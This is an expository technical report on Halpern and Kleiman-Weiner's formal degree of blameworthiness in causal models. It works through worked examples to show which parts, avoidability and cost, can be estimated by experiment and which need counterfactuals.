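# Degrees of blameworthiness in causal models: avoidability, cost, and which parts need counterfactuals

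## Causal models and the difference between interventions and counterfactuals

The degree of blameworthiness is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much an agent deserves blame for an outcome, given what else the agent could have done and the cost of doing it. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed it in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). They wanted to define the ingredients of moral responsibility precisely enough to compute, partly for autonomous systems such as driverless cars, though the agent need not be a machine. The three ingredients are causation (whether the action actually brought about the outcome), blameworthiness, and intention. They reused a definition of "actual cause" that Halpern had developed earlier with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and defined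 the other two themselves. They kept the three separate because they did not see exactly how to combine intention with degree of blame, and because a formal model can distinguish notions that ordinary English blurs, as when a careful driver causes a death without deserving blame or a poisoner intends a death that never happens.

All of these definitions start from a causal model. An experimenter could estimate some of the quantities in them by trying out actions and counting the results. Others depend on how things would have gone for the same person on the same occasion, and no number of experiments is enough to estimate those.

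### Models, contexts and interventions

A causal model consists of variables and equations. Exogenous variables stand for background factors, and their values come from outside the model. The equations determine the values of the endogenous variables, one of which, A, represents the agent's action.

Take the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people and an agent can pull a lever that diverts it onto a side track, where one person will die instead. Let A = 1 if the agent pulls the lever and A = 0 otherwise. Let O₁ = 1 if the five die and O₂ = 1 if the one person dies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner write two equations for the outcomes:

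O₁ = 1 − A

O₂ = A

In these equations, causes go on the right of the equals sign and the effect goes on the left. Rearranging O₁ = 1 − A into A = 1 − O₁ is valid algebra, but the causal reading would be absurd, because it would mean that the survival of the five moves the lever.

A context is one setting of all the background factors. The trolley model needs only one background factor, which leads the agent to pull or not to pull. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow only models without causal loops, so the endogenous variables can always be ordered so that each depends only on the background factors and on earlier variables. Given a context, we can work through the variables in this order and find exactly one value for each. A model together with a context is called a causal setting, and the complete list of values for the endogenous variables is called a world.

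We find what would happen under an action a by replacing the equation for A with A = a, keeping the other equations and the context fixed, and solving again. The formula [A←a]φ means "φ would hold if the agent did a", and it is true in a causal setting exactly when φ is true in the new solution. For example, in the context where the agent leaves the lever alone, the five die and the one lives, but [A←1](O₁ = 0 and O₂ = 1) is true in that same context. The same operation can set any endogenous variable, or several at once.

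Agents rarely know which causal setting they are in. They may be unsure of the equations, the context, or both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner represent this uncertainty with an epistemic state, which consists of a set of causal settings, a probability distribution over them before the agent acts, and a utility function that assigns a value to every world. Suppose the agent at the lever gives probability 0.9 to the two equations above and 0.1 to a model in which the lever has rusted through and the five die whatever happens. The probability that the five die if the agent pulls is then the total probability of the settings where [A←1](O₁ = 1) is true, which is 0.1.

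This scheme represents all uncertainty, whether about causal mechanisms or about chance, as a probability distribution over fully deterministic settings. An epistemic state therefore determines an answer to every question that can be stated in its variables, including questions on which the agent could never have had evidence.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: what we can learn by observing, what would happen if we intervened, and what would have happened in the same case if something had been different. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) work through an invented medical example where the three levels give very different answers.

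In one example, a quarter of the population has a natural resistance to some disease. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. With it, all resistant patients survive and all the others die. Doctors mostly prescribe the drug to patients with hypertension, a symptom that only resistant people show. Someone reading the hospital's records would see that 74% of treated patients survive, against 32% of untreated ones, and might conclude that the drug works. An experimenter who intervened would find the reverse, since 25% of patients survive if everyone gets the drug and 40% survive if no one does. The counterfactual question is how many of the patients who went untreated and died would have lived with the drug. The answer is about 2%, because nearly all of them lacked resistance.

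The second and third levels differ in which contexts' probabilities are added up. Suppose Y₁ is the value that an outcome Y would take in a given context if A were 1, and Y₀ is its value in that same context if A were 0. Interventional quantities, at the second level, use probabilities that involve one hypothetical world at a time, such as P(Y₁ = 1), the total probability of all contexts where Y would be 1 if A were 1. Counterfactual quantities, at the third level, use probabilities such as P(Y₁ = 1 and Y₀ = 0), which adds up only the contexts where Y would be 1 if A were 1 and would be 0 if A were 0, and so involves two hypothetical worlds at once.

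In *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, Wu and Wang (2026) classify a quantity as interventional if it needs only the separate distributions of Y₁ and Y₀, and as counterfactual if it needs their joint distribution. The difference P(Y₁ = 1) − P(Y₀ = 1) is interventional even though it compares two actions, because it uses each probability separately. A randomised trial with two arms estimates this difference.

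Wu and Wang also put nested counterfactuals on the third level. These set some variables to the values they would have had under a different action, as in "what would Y be if the agent did a, but this one variable took the value it would have had under a′?" Bareinboim and colleagues report that one can rewrite any nested counterfactual as an ordinary third-level statement.

The word "counterfactual" has a broad and a narrow sense. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner apply it to any statement of the form "the outcome would have occurred if the agent had performed a′ rather than a", and they describe evaluating such statements as the key to both blameworthiness and intention. In the narrow sense, which goes with Pearl's third level, the statement must also relate two worlds in the same context. "Had she pressed the other button, the chance of a death would have been one half" mentions an unperformed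 action but is still interventional, and one could check it by pressing that button on many similar occasions. "He died, and had she pressed the other button he would have lived" is counterfactual in the narrow sense, because it relates what happened in this context to what would have happened in the same context had she acted differently. From here on, this report uses only the narrow sense, because it is the useful one for asking what an experiment can show.

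The formula [A←a]φ can be used to define both interventional and counterfactual quantities. Its probability over an epistemic state, taken for one action at a time, is interventional. The probability that [A←a]φ and [A←a′](not φ) are both true in the same causal setting is counterfactual.

### Two buttons

The gap between interventions and counterfactuals is as wide as it can be in the following example. An agent must press one of two buttons, A = 0 or A = 1. A hidden fair coin U inside the machine shows 0 or 1, independently of whatever leads the agent to choose a button. Y = 1 means the victim dies.

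In model 1, the equation is Y = U, so the coin alone determines the outcome, whichever button is pressed. In model 2, Y = 1 exactly when A and U differ, so the coin determines which button is safe and which one kills.

| Coin | Probability | Model 1, press 0 | Model 1, press 1 | Model 2, press 0 | Model 2, press 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | 1/2 | lives | lives | lives | dies |
| U = 1 | 1/2 | dies | dies | dies | lives |

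Every column contains one death in two equally likely rows, so the probability of death is 1/2 under either button in either model. The remaining interventions do not distinguish the models either. Forcing Y to some value does not change A, since A does not depend on Y in either model, and forcing both A and Y sets both values in advance. Observation without intervention also fails to distinguish them. If the agent presses button 1 with probability p, then "the agent pressed 1 and the victim died" has probability p/2 in both models, although it requires the coin to show 1 in model 1 and 0 in model 2.

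The rows differ between the models. In model 1, the victim's fate is the same under both buttons whichever way the coin fell, while in model 2 the choice of button always determines whether he dies. Suppose the agent pressed 1 and the victim died. In model 1 the coin must have shown 1, and the victim would have died anyway, but in model 2 the coin must have shown 0, and the other button would have saved him.

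Many other models lie between these two. Suppose the machine follows model 2 on a random fraction q of occasions and model 1 on the rest, and observers can't see which. Each button still kills with probability 1/2, but the probability that the choice mattered is q, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Experimental data of this kind therefore doesn't narrow that range.

Bareinboim and colleagues adapt an example of Pearl's to give nearly the same pair of models, with a medical treatment in place of the buttons. A patient took the treatment and died. In one model the patient would have died anyway, and in the other the patient would have lived if left untreated. They remark that deciding who or what is to blame can depend on this difference.

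More data would not help, because nobody can press both buttons on the same coin toss. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) states this obstacle as the assumption that any one unit, such as a patient or a single round of a game, can go through a given causal mechanism at most once. Giving a patient the drug, then an antidote, then a placebo does not get around this, because the patient may have changed in the meantime and is in effect a new subject.

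Experiments can measure some quantities near the border between interventions and counterfactuals. If an experimenter records what people were about to choose and then randomises what they actually do, the experimenter can see how those inclined towards one option fare under the other. In Pearl's notation, that quantity is on the third level. Wu and Wang put it on the second, since it needs only separate distributions within one group of people, though they say openly that this is a matter of convention. No such procedure can answer the two-button question. Yang and Bareinboim (2025), in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, note that no randomised experiment can sample the probability that the outcome would happen under one action but not under the other in the same context. For death under button 1 and survival under button 0, that probability is 0 in model 1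 and 1/2 in model 2.

### How general the gap is

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the buttons case is typical. For a given model, the counterfactual level collapses into the interventional one if every model with the same observable variables and the same interventional probabilities also has the same counterfactual probabilities. Experiments would then be enough to determine the counterfactual probabilities. Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem covers models without loops whose observable variables take finitely many values. Among these, the models where any level collapses into a lower one form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from a smooth distribution has probability zero of being one of them.

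The proof constructs a second model from almost any given model. It takes two background settings in which some variable would respond differently to an intervention, and swaps the two responses with a small probability. If the swap is done carefully, every single-world probability stays the same, but some joint probability across worlds changes.

Exceptions can occur even though they have measure zero, and the trolley case is one. Pulling the lever is certain to spare the five and leaving it is certain to kill them, so anyone who knows those two interventional facts also knows what would have happened in every context. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) gives fully deterministic models as the simple case of collapse, where the interventional facts settle the counterfactual ones. Philosophers' examples tend to stipulate certainty, so they are unusually likely to be exceptions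 and are a poor guide to ordinary cases where chance affects the outcome.

The gap also arises with numerical outcomes. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, imagines a randomised trial of a drug at doses from 0 to 10, where average health at each dose follows a known curve and individual scores vary around it. A patient called Alice took dose 4 and scored 5, well below the average of about 7.8. Two models that fit every possible result of the trial give different answers for how she would have scored at dose 6, where the average is about 9.7. In one, patients keep their rank from dose to dose, and she would have scored about 6.9. In the other, patients who do badly at low doses do well at high ones, and she would have scored about 12.6.

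Extra assumptions can close the gap, and Bareinboim and colleagues note that their theorem does not rule out causal inference in general. Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, give conditions on the equations under which all the counterfactual answers follow, such as outcomes that always move in one direction as the background factors increase. For example, suppose that button 1 never saves anyone whom button 0 would kill. Since both buttons kill half the time, the choice of button never changes who dies, and model 1 is right. But this conclusion depends on the assumption, which the trials did not support. De Lara therefore treats such assumptions as choices that the analyst should make openly.

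We can also tell the two models apart by looking inside the machine. The theorem holds the list of observable variables fixed, and that list did not include the coin, which was hidden. Once somebody can see the coin, a few trials of each button while it shows 0 are enough.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether these questions have answers when no hidden fact settles them. In 2000 the statistician Philip Dawid called untestable counterfactuals "metaphysical" and urged that causal analysis do without them. Pearl's approach assumes that behind any probabilistic model lies a deterministic one with further hidden variables, and the causal settings of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner are deterministic in the same way. Sander Beckers (2025) argues in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* that Dawid was right to doubt the hidden variables, which in some simple cases correspond to nothing real,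 but wrong to give up on counterfactual probabilities. On Beckers's proposal, if a model contains every real factor that bears on the outcome and chance still remains, the outcomes under different actions are statistically independent. If the coin is replaced with a machine that kills by pure chance, with probability 1/2 whichever button the agent presses, this rule makes the probability that the choice mattered 1/2. The interventional facts are the same as in models 1 and 2, where the answers were 0 and 1.

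## How far the agent could have avoided the outcome

We usually blame people for an outcome only if they could have made it less likely by acting differently. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure how much less likely with a quantity written δ, the avoidability of the outcome. For an action a, an alternative a′ and an outcome φ, they define

δ = max(0, Pr([A←a]φ) − Pr([A←a′]φ)).

Here Pr([A←a]φ) is the total probability, in the epistemic state, of the causal settings where φ would hold if the agent did a. The other term is the same total for a′. Their difference is how much more probable the outcome is under a than under a′. The max turns a negative difference into zero, so an agent who took the safer of the two actions gets δ = 0. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) justify making δ a factor in blame on the grounds that we can hardly blame someone for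 an outcome he does not believe he can affect.

The arrows matter because they stand for interventions, and death rates under intervention can differ from those observed. In the earlier hospital example, doctors mostly gave a harmful drug to patients with a natural resistance. In the hospital's records, 26% of treated patients and 68% of untreated patients died. Using those figures in the formula would give δ = 0 for treating a patient who then dies. But 75% of patients would die if everyone took the drug and 60% if no one did, so the correct value is 0.15 for a doctor who knows these figures and nothing about the particular patient.

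Pr is the probability before the agent acts, since that is when the agent has to choose. If we instead updated Pr on the action and the outcome, δ would become the probability of necessity, which is a counterfactual quantity. For example, if the agent presses 1 on the two-button machine and the victim dies, δ would be 1 in model 2, where the other button would have saved him, and 0 in model 1, where he would have died anyway.

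Because Pr gives the probabilities before the action, δ can also be positive for an outcome that never happens. *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation* (2021) describes an agent who hesitates to save a stranger, gets a lucky second chance, and then rescues the stranger. The paper assigns this agent some responsibility for risking the stranger's death, on the grounds that chance events outside an agent's influence should not change how responsible the agent is. The definition of δ fits this view. If the second chance has probability 0.3 and the agent is sure to take it, hesitating has δ = 0.7 relative to an immediate rescue, whether or not the second chance arrives.

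### Blame for outcomes

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate the definition with a variant of the trolley problem. The agent leaves the lever alone, so six people die. If the agent had pulled it, the first five would still have died, but the sixth would have died only with probability 0.2. The first two rows below are their example, and the others apply the same formula to different descriptions of what happened.

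| Outcome φ | Probability if the agent leaves the lever | Probability if the agent pulls it | δ for leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first five die | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The sixth person dies | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| All six die | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| At least one person dies | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Pulling the lever was clearly the better choice, yet the agent gets no blame for the first five deaths. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that an agent is to blame for an outcome φ only if another action would have been better in a way that affects φ. They compare this to how a prosecutor typically asks which particular outcomes a defendant is blameworthy for.

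In the original trolley problem, an agent who pulls the lever has δ = 1 for the death of the one person, and an agent who leaves it alone has δ = 1 for the deaths of the five. The formula doesn't depend on how bad φ is, so we can't tell from these numbers alone which agent acted better. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the agent who pulls the lever is fully blameworthy for the single death, although most people think it reasonable to pull it. They add that others might prefer the word "responsible" here.

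### Why experiments can settle it

δ is an interventional quantity because it uses the probability of φ under each action separately. To calculate it, we solve the model in every causal setting with A = a and add up the probabilities of the settings where φ holds. We then do the same with A = a′, subtract the second total from the first, and replace a negative result with zero. We don't need to know which settings are in both totals. A two-arm trial can therefore estimate δ, as long as the probabilities in the epistemic state are meant to match real frequencies.

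Whether experiments can determine this measure depends on whether we replace negative values with zero before or after averaging. Suppose we score each setting 1 if φ holds only under a, −1 if it holds only under a′, and 0 if the action makes no difference. The average score, weighted by probability, is again Pr([A←a]φ) − Pr([A←a′]φ). But if we replace each −1 with zero before averaging, we get the probability that φ holds under a and fails under a′ in the same setting. This quantity is counterfactual, and experiments cannot determine it, as we saw in the two-button example.

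### The blind guess

In both models, each button on the two-button machine kills with probability 1/2, so δ = 0 whichever button the agent presses. This seems right in model 1, where the choice of button made no difference. It seems less clearly right in model 2, where the agent guessed and the victim died, but he would have lived if she had pressed the other button.

Philosophers call this resultant luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* describes cases in which two people have the same intentions and make the same plans, but things turn out very differently. If we can correctly assess the two people differently, there is resultant *moral* luck. δ involves no resultant moral luck, because it is the same whether or not the agent's guess killed someone.

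The political philosopher Peter Vallentyne (2010), in *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, imagines two people who throw rocks at a window with the same aim, but a gust of wind makes one of them miss. He argues that the two are equally responsible in the strictest sense, because the wind reflects nothing about either person's agency. But he thinks most people have a broader notion in mind when they hold someone accountable, and on that notion only the person who broke the window is responsible for breaking it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a view that luck can acceptably affect *what* someone is responsible for, as when a murderer succeeds and is therefore responsible for a death.

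Zero seems right for what δ measures. Nobody could have told the agent beforehand which button to prefer, and a rule such as "always press 0" would have saved no lives on average. The family's complaint is about causation, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assess separately.

Some of the discomfort may also come from suspecting that the agent could have done something else. Suppose she could have looked at the coin before choosing. In model 2, looking and then pressing the safe button reduces the probability of death to 0, so guessing blindly has δ = 1/2 relative to looking. In model 1, looking doesn't help, so δ stays at 0. The option of looking therefore distinguishes two models that the buttons alone could not. This requires no counterfactual quantity, because an experimenter could test "look, then press the safe button" like any other action.

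### The chance that the choice mattered

The probability of necessity and sufficiency is the probability that the outcome happens under a and does not happen under a′ in the same context. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out exactly how far data can narrow it down. If all we have is the probability of the outcome under each action, it lies between

max(0, Pr([A←a]φ) − Pr([A←a′]φ)) and min(Pr([A←a]φ), 1 − Pr([A←a′]φ)).

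The lower limit is δ. These bounds are also sharp, meaning that no one can tighten them without further data or assumptions.

To see where they come from, suppose the outcome has probability 0.7 under a and 0.4 under a′. Every case belongs to one of four types, according to what would happen under each action. Here are two ways to divide 100 cases that both fit those figures:

| What would happen | Fewest cases where a is to blame | Most cases where a is to blame |
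|---|---|---|
| Outcome under both actions | 40 | 10 |
| Outcome under a only | 30 | 60 |
| Outcome under a′ only | 0 | 30 |
| Outcome under neither | 30 | 0 |

In both columns, the first two rows add up to 70, and the first and third add up to 40. So there must be 30 more cases where only a produces the outcome than cases where only a′ does. If a never prevents the outcome, there are 30 cases where only a produces it. There can be at most 60, because then no cases are left in the last row. The probability of necessity and sufficiency can therefore be anything from 0.3 to 0.6, while δ is 0.3 throughout.

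We can read δ as a net figure, the number of people whom action a harms minus the number it protects. In the right-hand column, a brings the outcome on 60 people who would have escaped it and spares 30 who would have suffered it. The net figure is what matters for the decision of an agent who can't tell which type of case is at hand. But someone asking how likely the choice was to matter to a particular victim needs the gross figure, which may be much higher than δ.

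The two coincide when a never prevents an outcome that would have happened under a′. Tian and Pearl call this condition monotonicity and note that epidemiologists often call it "no prevention", meaning that exposure to the risk factor never helps anybody. Trials of a and a′ then determine the probability of necessity and sufficiency, although nobody can observe the joint event. The lever case satisfies the condition because leaving the lever alone is certain to kill the sixth person and so can never save him. The probability that the choice mattered is therefore exactly 0.8.

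Data from people who choose freely can raise the lower limit above δ. For example, the trial results might still be 0.7 and 0.4, while 90% of people suffer the outcome when they choose freely. Only 40% would suffer it if everyone did a′, so at least 50% suffer it now but would escape it under a′. These people must have chosen a, so the probability of necessity and sufficiency is at least 0.5, even though δ is still 0.3.

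Knowing how the probabilities differ between kinds of case can also narrow the range. Suppose half the cases have a visible trait. Under a, the outcome is certain in those cases and has probability 0.4 in the rest. Under a′, it has probability 0.4 in both groups. The overall figures are again 0.7 and 0.4, but applying the bounds to each group and averaging gives a range of 0.3 to 0.5. Xie and Li (2026), in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, extend this approach to incomplete knowledge of the causal structure, including intermediate steps between action and outcome. In simulations, their ranges were consistently narrower than Tian and Pearl's, but their method still generally gives a range rather than a single value.

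### A mistaken description

Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, write that the degree of blameworthiness "takes the expectation of an actual-causation quantity over an epistemic state". This is wrong, because the definition compares two probabilities and then reduces the result for cost, with no test of whether the action caused the outcome.

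The description does fit an older measure with a similar name, the degree of *blame* that Chockler and Halpern (2004) defined in *Responsibility and blame*. They first define a degree of responsibility as 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the action. The degree of blame is the expected degree of responsibility over an epistemic state.

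The two-button machine shows that the measures differ in substance. In model 2, pressing button 1 kills the victim half the time, and in those cases changing only the choice of button would have prevented the death. The degree of responsibility is then 1, so the degree of blame is 1/2. In model 1, the death never depends on the button, so the degree of blame is 0. The degree of blameworthiness, δ, is 0 in both models. The degree of blame differs because it averages causal verdicts, which depend on facts that experiments can't reveal, while δ does not depend on those facts. The slip is in a passage on related work, and Urbaniak and colleagues do not rely on it for their own method.

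### Other ways to ask whether the agent could have done otherwise

The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees use an idea that looks close to δ. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), they hold a person responsible for an outcome if the person's conduct came from an autonomous choice, the conduct was a causal factor in the outcome, and the person had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. They make the last condition precise with the "avoidance potential" of an action, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner paraphrase as roughly the probability that the action does not result in the outcome. If the outcome has probability 0.7 under a and 0.4 under a′, the avoidance potentials on this paraphrase are 0.3 and 0.6, and δ is the difference between them.

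But Braham and van Hees use the comparison to decide whether someone is responsible at all, so a tiny gap can count as much as a large one. They also assign responsibility only for outcomes that have happened. *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation* contrasts its view of the hesitant rescuer with their account, which puts more emphasis on the actual outcome. Their agents are uncertain only about what other people will do, so to describe the two-button machine we would have to treat the coin as a second player.

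Vallentyne measures responsibility by how much a choice raises the objective chance of the outcome, but his baseline is the chance just before the choice, given only that the agent will make some autonomous choice. This baseline depends on the agent's dispositions. In the example where the outcome has probability 0.7 if the agent does a and 0.4 otherwise, someone who was 90% likely to do a had a baseline of 0.67, so doing a raised the chance by only 0.03. Someone who was 10% likely to do a had a baseline of 0.43, so doing it raised the chance by 0.27. Vallentyne's account therefore makes the person who was likely to do a far less responsible for the same act, whereas δ is 0.3 for both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner object that dispositions are hard to determine. They also object that a designer of autonomous agents would want an agent's dispositions to depend partly on moral responsibility,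 which would be circular on Vallentyne's account.

Vallentyne also accepts that if determinism is true, no one is responsible for any outcome, since a choice that was already certain can't change the chance of any outcome. Determinism doesn't affect the value of δ, because we calculate it by setting the action to each option in turn, however likely the agent was to choose it.

A much stricter test is whether the agent had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever anyone else did. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, illustrate it with an accident involving Naumov's uncle. He braked at a yellow light and a lorry hit his car from behind. The lorry was too heavy to stop in time, so its driver could not have prevented the collision. The uncle could have prevented it by driving on, so by this test he is the one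 responsible.

Jiang and Naumov's other examples show how much the test can differ from δ. In many American states, a prisoner on death row escapes execution only if both the clemency board and the governor support clemency. Neither can prevent an execution alone, so if both refuse and the prisoner turns out to have been innocent, nobody is responsible under the test, which Jiang and Naumov call a responsibility gap. Suppose the governor had thought the board 60% likely to support clemency. Refusing made execution certain, and supporting clemency would have made it 40% likely, so the governor's δ is 0.6.

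The guarantee test can also find an agent responsible when their δ is small. If two factories pollute a river and the fish die only when both do, either factory could have guaranteed the fish's survival by not polluting, so the test finds both responsible. But if one factory's managers reasonably thought the other had only a 1% chance of polluting, their δ is 0.01. Being able to rule out an outcome is weak grounds for blame when the outcome was already very unlikely. The test also leaves out anyone who could have greatly reduced a risk but not eliminated it, and most real precautions only reduce risk.

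### Which alternatives count

So far δ has compared an action with one alternative at a time. When there are several, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the one that gives the most blame. Leaving cost aside, adding alternatives can therefore raise the result but never lower it. In the lever case, δ for the first five deaths was 0. If the agent could also have pulled an emergency brake that works half the time, δ would be 0.5.

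δ also depends on how finely the model divides the alternatives. Suppose a driver carries straight on and hits a cyclist, when swerving left would have missed the cyclist and swerving right would not. If the model treats left and right as separate actions, δ is 1. If it has a single action called "swerve", with a background factor equally likely to send the car either way, δ is 1/2. The coarser model is reasonable for a driver who could not control which way the car swerved, but too lenient for one who could.

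The formula doesn't determine what belongs on the list. Braham and van Hees discuss a known puzzle in which a neighbour promised to water a plant and let it die, but the Queen of England didn't water it either. They leave her out of the model from the start, and acknowledge that doing so selects whose behaviour is open to judgement. If a model gave her the option of watering the plant, her δ for its death would be 1.

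Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat praise differently from blame because of a similar problem. If Bob does nothing and Tom lives, δ for Tom's survival is 1, because Bob could have shot him. It would be strange to praise Bob for that, so for praise they compare an action only with a default, such as doing nothing. For blame they compare it with every available action, however much that action would demand of the agent. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, δ for Tom's death is still 1, and only the cost of saving him can reduce Bob's blame.

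## The cost of acting otherwise

Few people would blame Bob for refusing to die in Tom's place, even though δ for Tom's death is 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that blame must also depend on the alternative's cost to the agent, which can be effort, time, distress or, as here, his life. They therefore reduce δ when the alternative would have cost more than the agent's actual action.

### The full formula

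Let c(a) be the expected cost of action a, measured in units of utility. The degree of blameworthiness of a for the outcome φ, relative to one alternative a′, is

db(a, a′, φ) = δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N.

We calculate this for every alternative, and the largest result is the agent's overall degree of blameworthiness. The fraction is 1 if the alternative costs no more than a, and it falls linearly as the extra cost rises. The balance parameter N must be greater than the cost of every action, and the larger it is, the less a given extra cost lowers the fraction.

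Suppose dying would cost Bob 90 and doing nothing costs him 0. With N = 100, his degree of blameworthiness is 1 × 10/100 = 0.1. With N = 1000 it is 0.91, and it approaches 1 as N grows. Like δ, the cost depends on probabilities from before the action. If saving Tom had carried only a 1% risk of death, its expected cost would have been 0.9, and with N = 100 Bob's degree of blameworthiness would have been 0.991.

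When there are several alternatives, N can also change which one the agent is blamed for not taking. Suppose a bystander sees a swimmer in trouble and does nothing, which leaves the swimmer with a 90% chance of drowning. Calling a lifeguard would have reduced this to 50%, and swimming out to 10%.

| Alternative | δ for doing nothing | Extra cost | Blame if N = 10 | Blame if N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
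| Call a lifeguard | 0.4 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Swim out | 0.8 | 6 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

With N = 10, the bystander's blame is 0.36, for not calling. With N = 20, it is 0.56, for not swimming out. The reason for the blame changes at N = 11.

Cost can only reduce blame in this formula. A poisoner who spends months on preparations gets no more blame than one who acts on impulse, because leaving the victim alone would have cost neither of them more than the poisoning did. The formula also ignores why the agent rejected the alternative. The danger of swimming out reduces blame as much for a bystander who stays on the beach out of spite as for one who is afraid of drowning.

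Whether that is right depends on why cost should reduce blame. *The importance of epistemic intentions in ascription of responsibility* suggests one reason in its explanation of an experiment on people who act without finding out the consequences. Someone who skips an easy check shows little concern for others, whereas someone who skips a difficult one may well care about them but think the check is not worth the effort. If cost matters only as evidence of how much the agent cares, it does not reduce the blame of the spiteful bystander, whose motive we already know. In the formula, however, cost reduces blame regardless of what it shows about how much the agent cares.

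### How to measure the cost of an action

The utility function assigns values to whole worlds, so it doesn't put a separate price on effort or danger. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner get around this by picking out some of the variables as action-cost variables, which describe how burdensome an action is. They then compare two worlds in each causal setting. One is the world that the setting produces without any intervention, which we can call the natural course. The other is the same except that the action-cost variables, written O_c, take the values they would have had if the agent had done a. Anything that depends on those variables changes with them. The cost is the expected difference in utility:

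c(a) = the sum, over all causal settings, of Pr(setting) × [U(natural course) − U(natural course with O_c as it would be under a)].

In Bob's case, the natural course is that he does nothing and Tom dies. In the second world, Bob also dies, and Tom still dies as long as the equation for Tom's survival depends on Bob's action rather than Bob's death. The definition therefore measures the burden of the sacrifice separately from the good it would have done.

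Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also impose two conditions on the choice of action-cost variables:

- In every setting and for every action, giving these variables their values under that action must leave the agent no better off than in the natural course. This ensures that costs are never negative.
- Changing all of these variables must be at least as bad as changing only some of them. This excludes variables that describe a benefit of the action, which would offset the others.

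The first condition in effect requires the natural course to impose the least burden in every setting. It therefore fails if there is even a small probability that Bob would have sacrificed himself. In the settings where he does, he dies in the natural course, so giving the variables their values under "do nothing" would keep him alive and raise utility, which the condition forbids. A modeller can meet the condition by taking an easy default, such as doing nothing, as the natural course and treating every other action as an intervention.

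In the shorter version of the paper, published in the conference proceedings, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner take the absolute value of the utility of the second world in a single causal setting. The longer version improves on this by comparing the burden with what would have happened anyway, and by averaging over settings so that it also works for an agent who doesn't know which setting is the real one.

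### Why this cost can be counterfactual

In the definition's second world, the action-cost variables have the values they would have had under a, while everything else follows the natural course in the same context. The cost is therefore a nested counterfactual, so the degree of blameworthiness can differ between two models that give the same result for every possible experiment. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not discuss this, but it follows from their definition.

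To see this, suppose a bystander can either help a victim or do nothing, and doing nothing is the natural course. Two hidden fair coins, U₁ and U₂, affect what happens:

- If she helps, the victim always survives, but she gets injured if U₂ shows 1.
- If she does nothing, she stays unhurt, and the victim survives only if U₁ shows 1.

In one model the two coins always match, and in the other they always differ. The victim's survival is worth 20 to the bystander. An injury costs her 2 if the victim lives but 10 if the victim dies, perhaps because it is easier to bear when the victim survives. The injury is the only action-cost variable.

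| Model | U₁ | U₂ | Victim in the natural course | Bystander if she helps | Cost of helping in this setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins match | 1 | 1 | lives | injured | 2 |
| Coins match | 0 | 0 | dies | unhurt | 0 |
| Coins differ | 1 | 0 | lives | unhurt | 0 |
| Coins differ | 0 | 1 | dies | injured | 10 |

Each row has probability 1/2 within its model, so the expected cost of helping is 1 in the first model, where the coins match, and 5 in the second, where they differ. In both models, the victim dies with probability 1/2 if the bystander does nothing and never dies if she helps, so δ = 0.5. With N = 10, her degree of blameworthiness for letting the victim die is 0.5 × 9/10 = 0.45 in the first model and 0.5 × 5/10 = 0.25 in the second.

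No experiment can distinguish the two models. U₁ matters only if she does nothing and U₂ matters only if she helps, so nothing in any single world depends on both coins. An experimenter could set the injury or the victim's fate directly, but that would only override one of the coins. If the coins were independent, the cost would be 3 and the blame 0.35. Other degrees of correlation can produce any degree of blame between 0.25 and 0.45.

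The cost of 5 is also hard to justify. It comes entirely from a case where the bystander is injured and the victim dies, which can never happen because the victim always lives if she helps. Helping gives her a 50% chance of an injury that would lower her utility by 2, so it seems more natural to put the cost of helping at 1 in both models. We could get this answer by changing the definition to compare her expected utility if she helps with her expected utility if she helps and an intervention keeps her unhurt, instead of adding the injury to the natural course. Each expectation concerns one hypothetical world at a time, so this version of the cost is interventional. Her blame would then be 0.45 whether or not the coins match.

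Even under the original definition, interventions are often enough. In Bob's case, the sacrifice is certain to kill him, so the second world is the natural course with an ordinary intervention that sets "Bob dies" to true. Interventions are not enough only when the burden of an action varies with the context.

Interventions are also enough if utility is the sum of one part for the action-cost variables and one for everything else, and the action-cost variables don't affect anything else of value. The second part is then the same in both worlds and cancels out, so the cost is the expected burden of a minus the expected burden of the natural course. For example, if an injury lowered the bystander's utility by 2 whether or not the victim lived, the cost of helping would be 1 in both models.

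Friedenberg and Halpern avoid the issue in their simplified 2019 version by dropping the utility function and assuming that each action comes with a given expected cost. The rest of the formula is unchanged, so the whole degree of blameworthiness becomes interventional once we have those costs. Someone still has to choose the costs, but they can set the cost of helping to 1.

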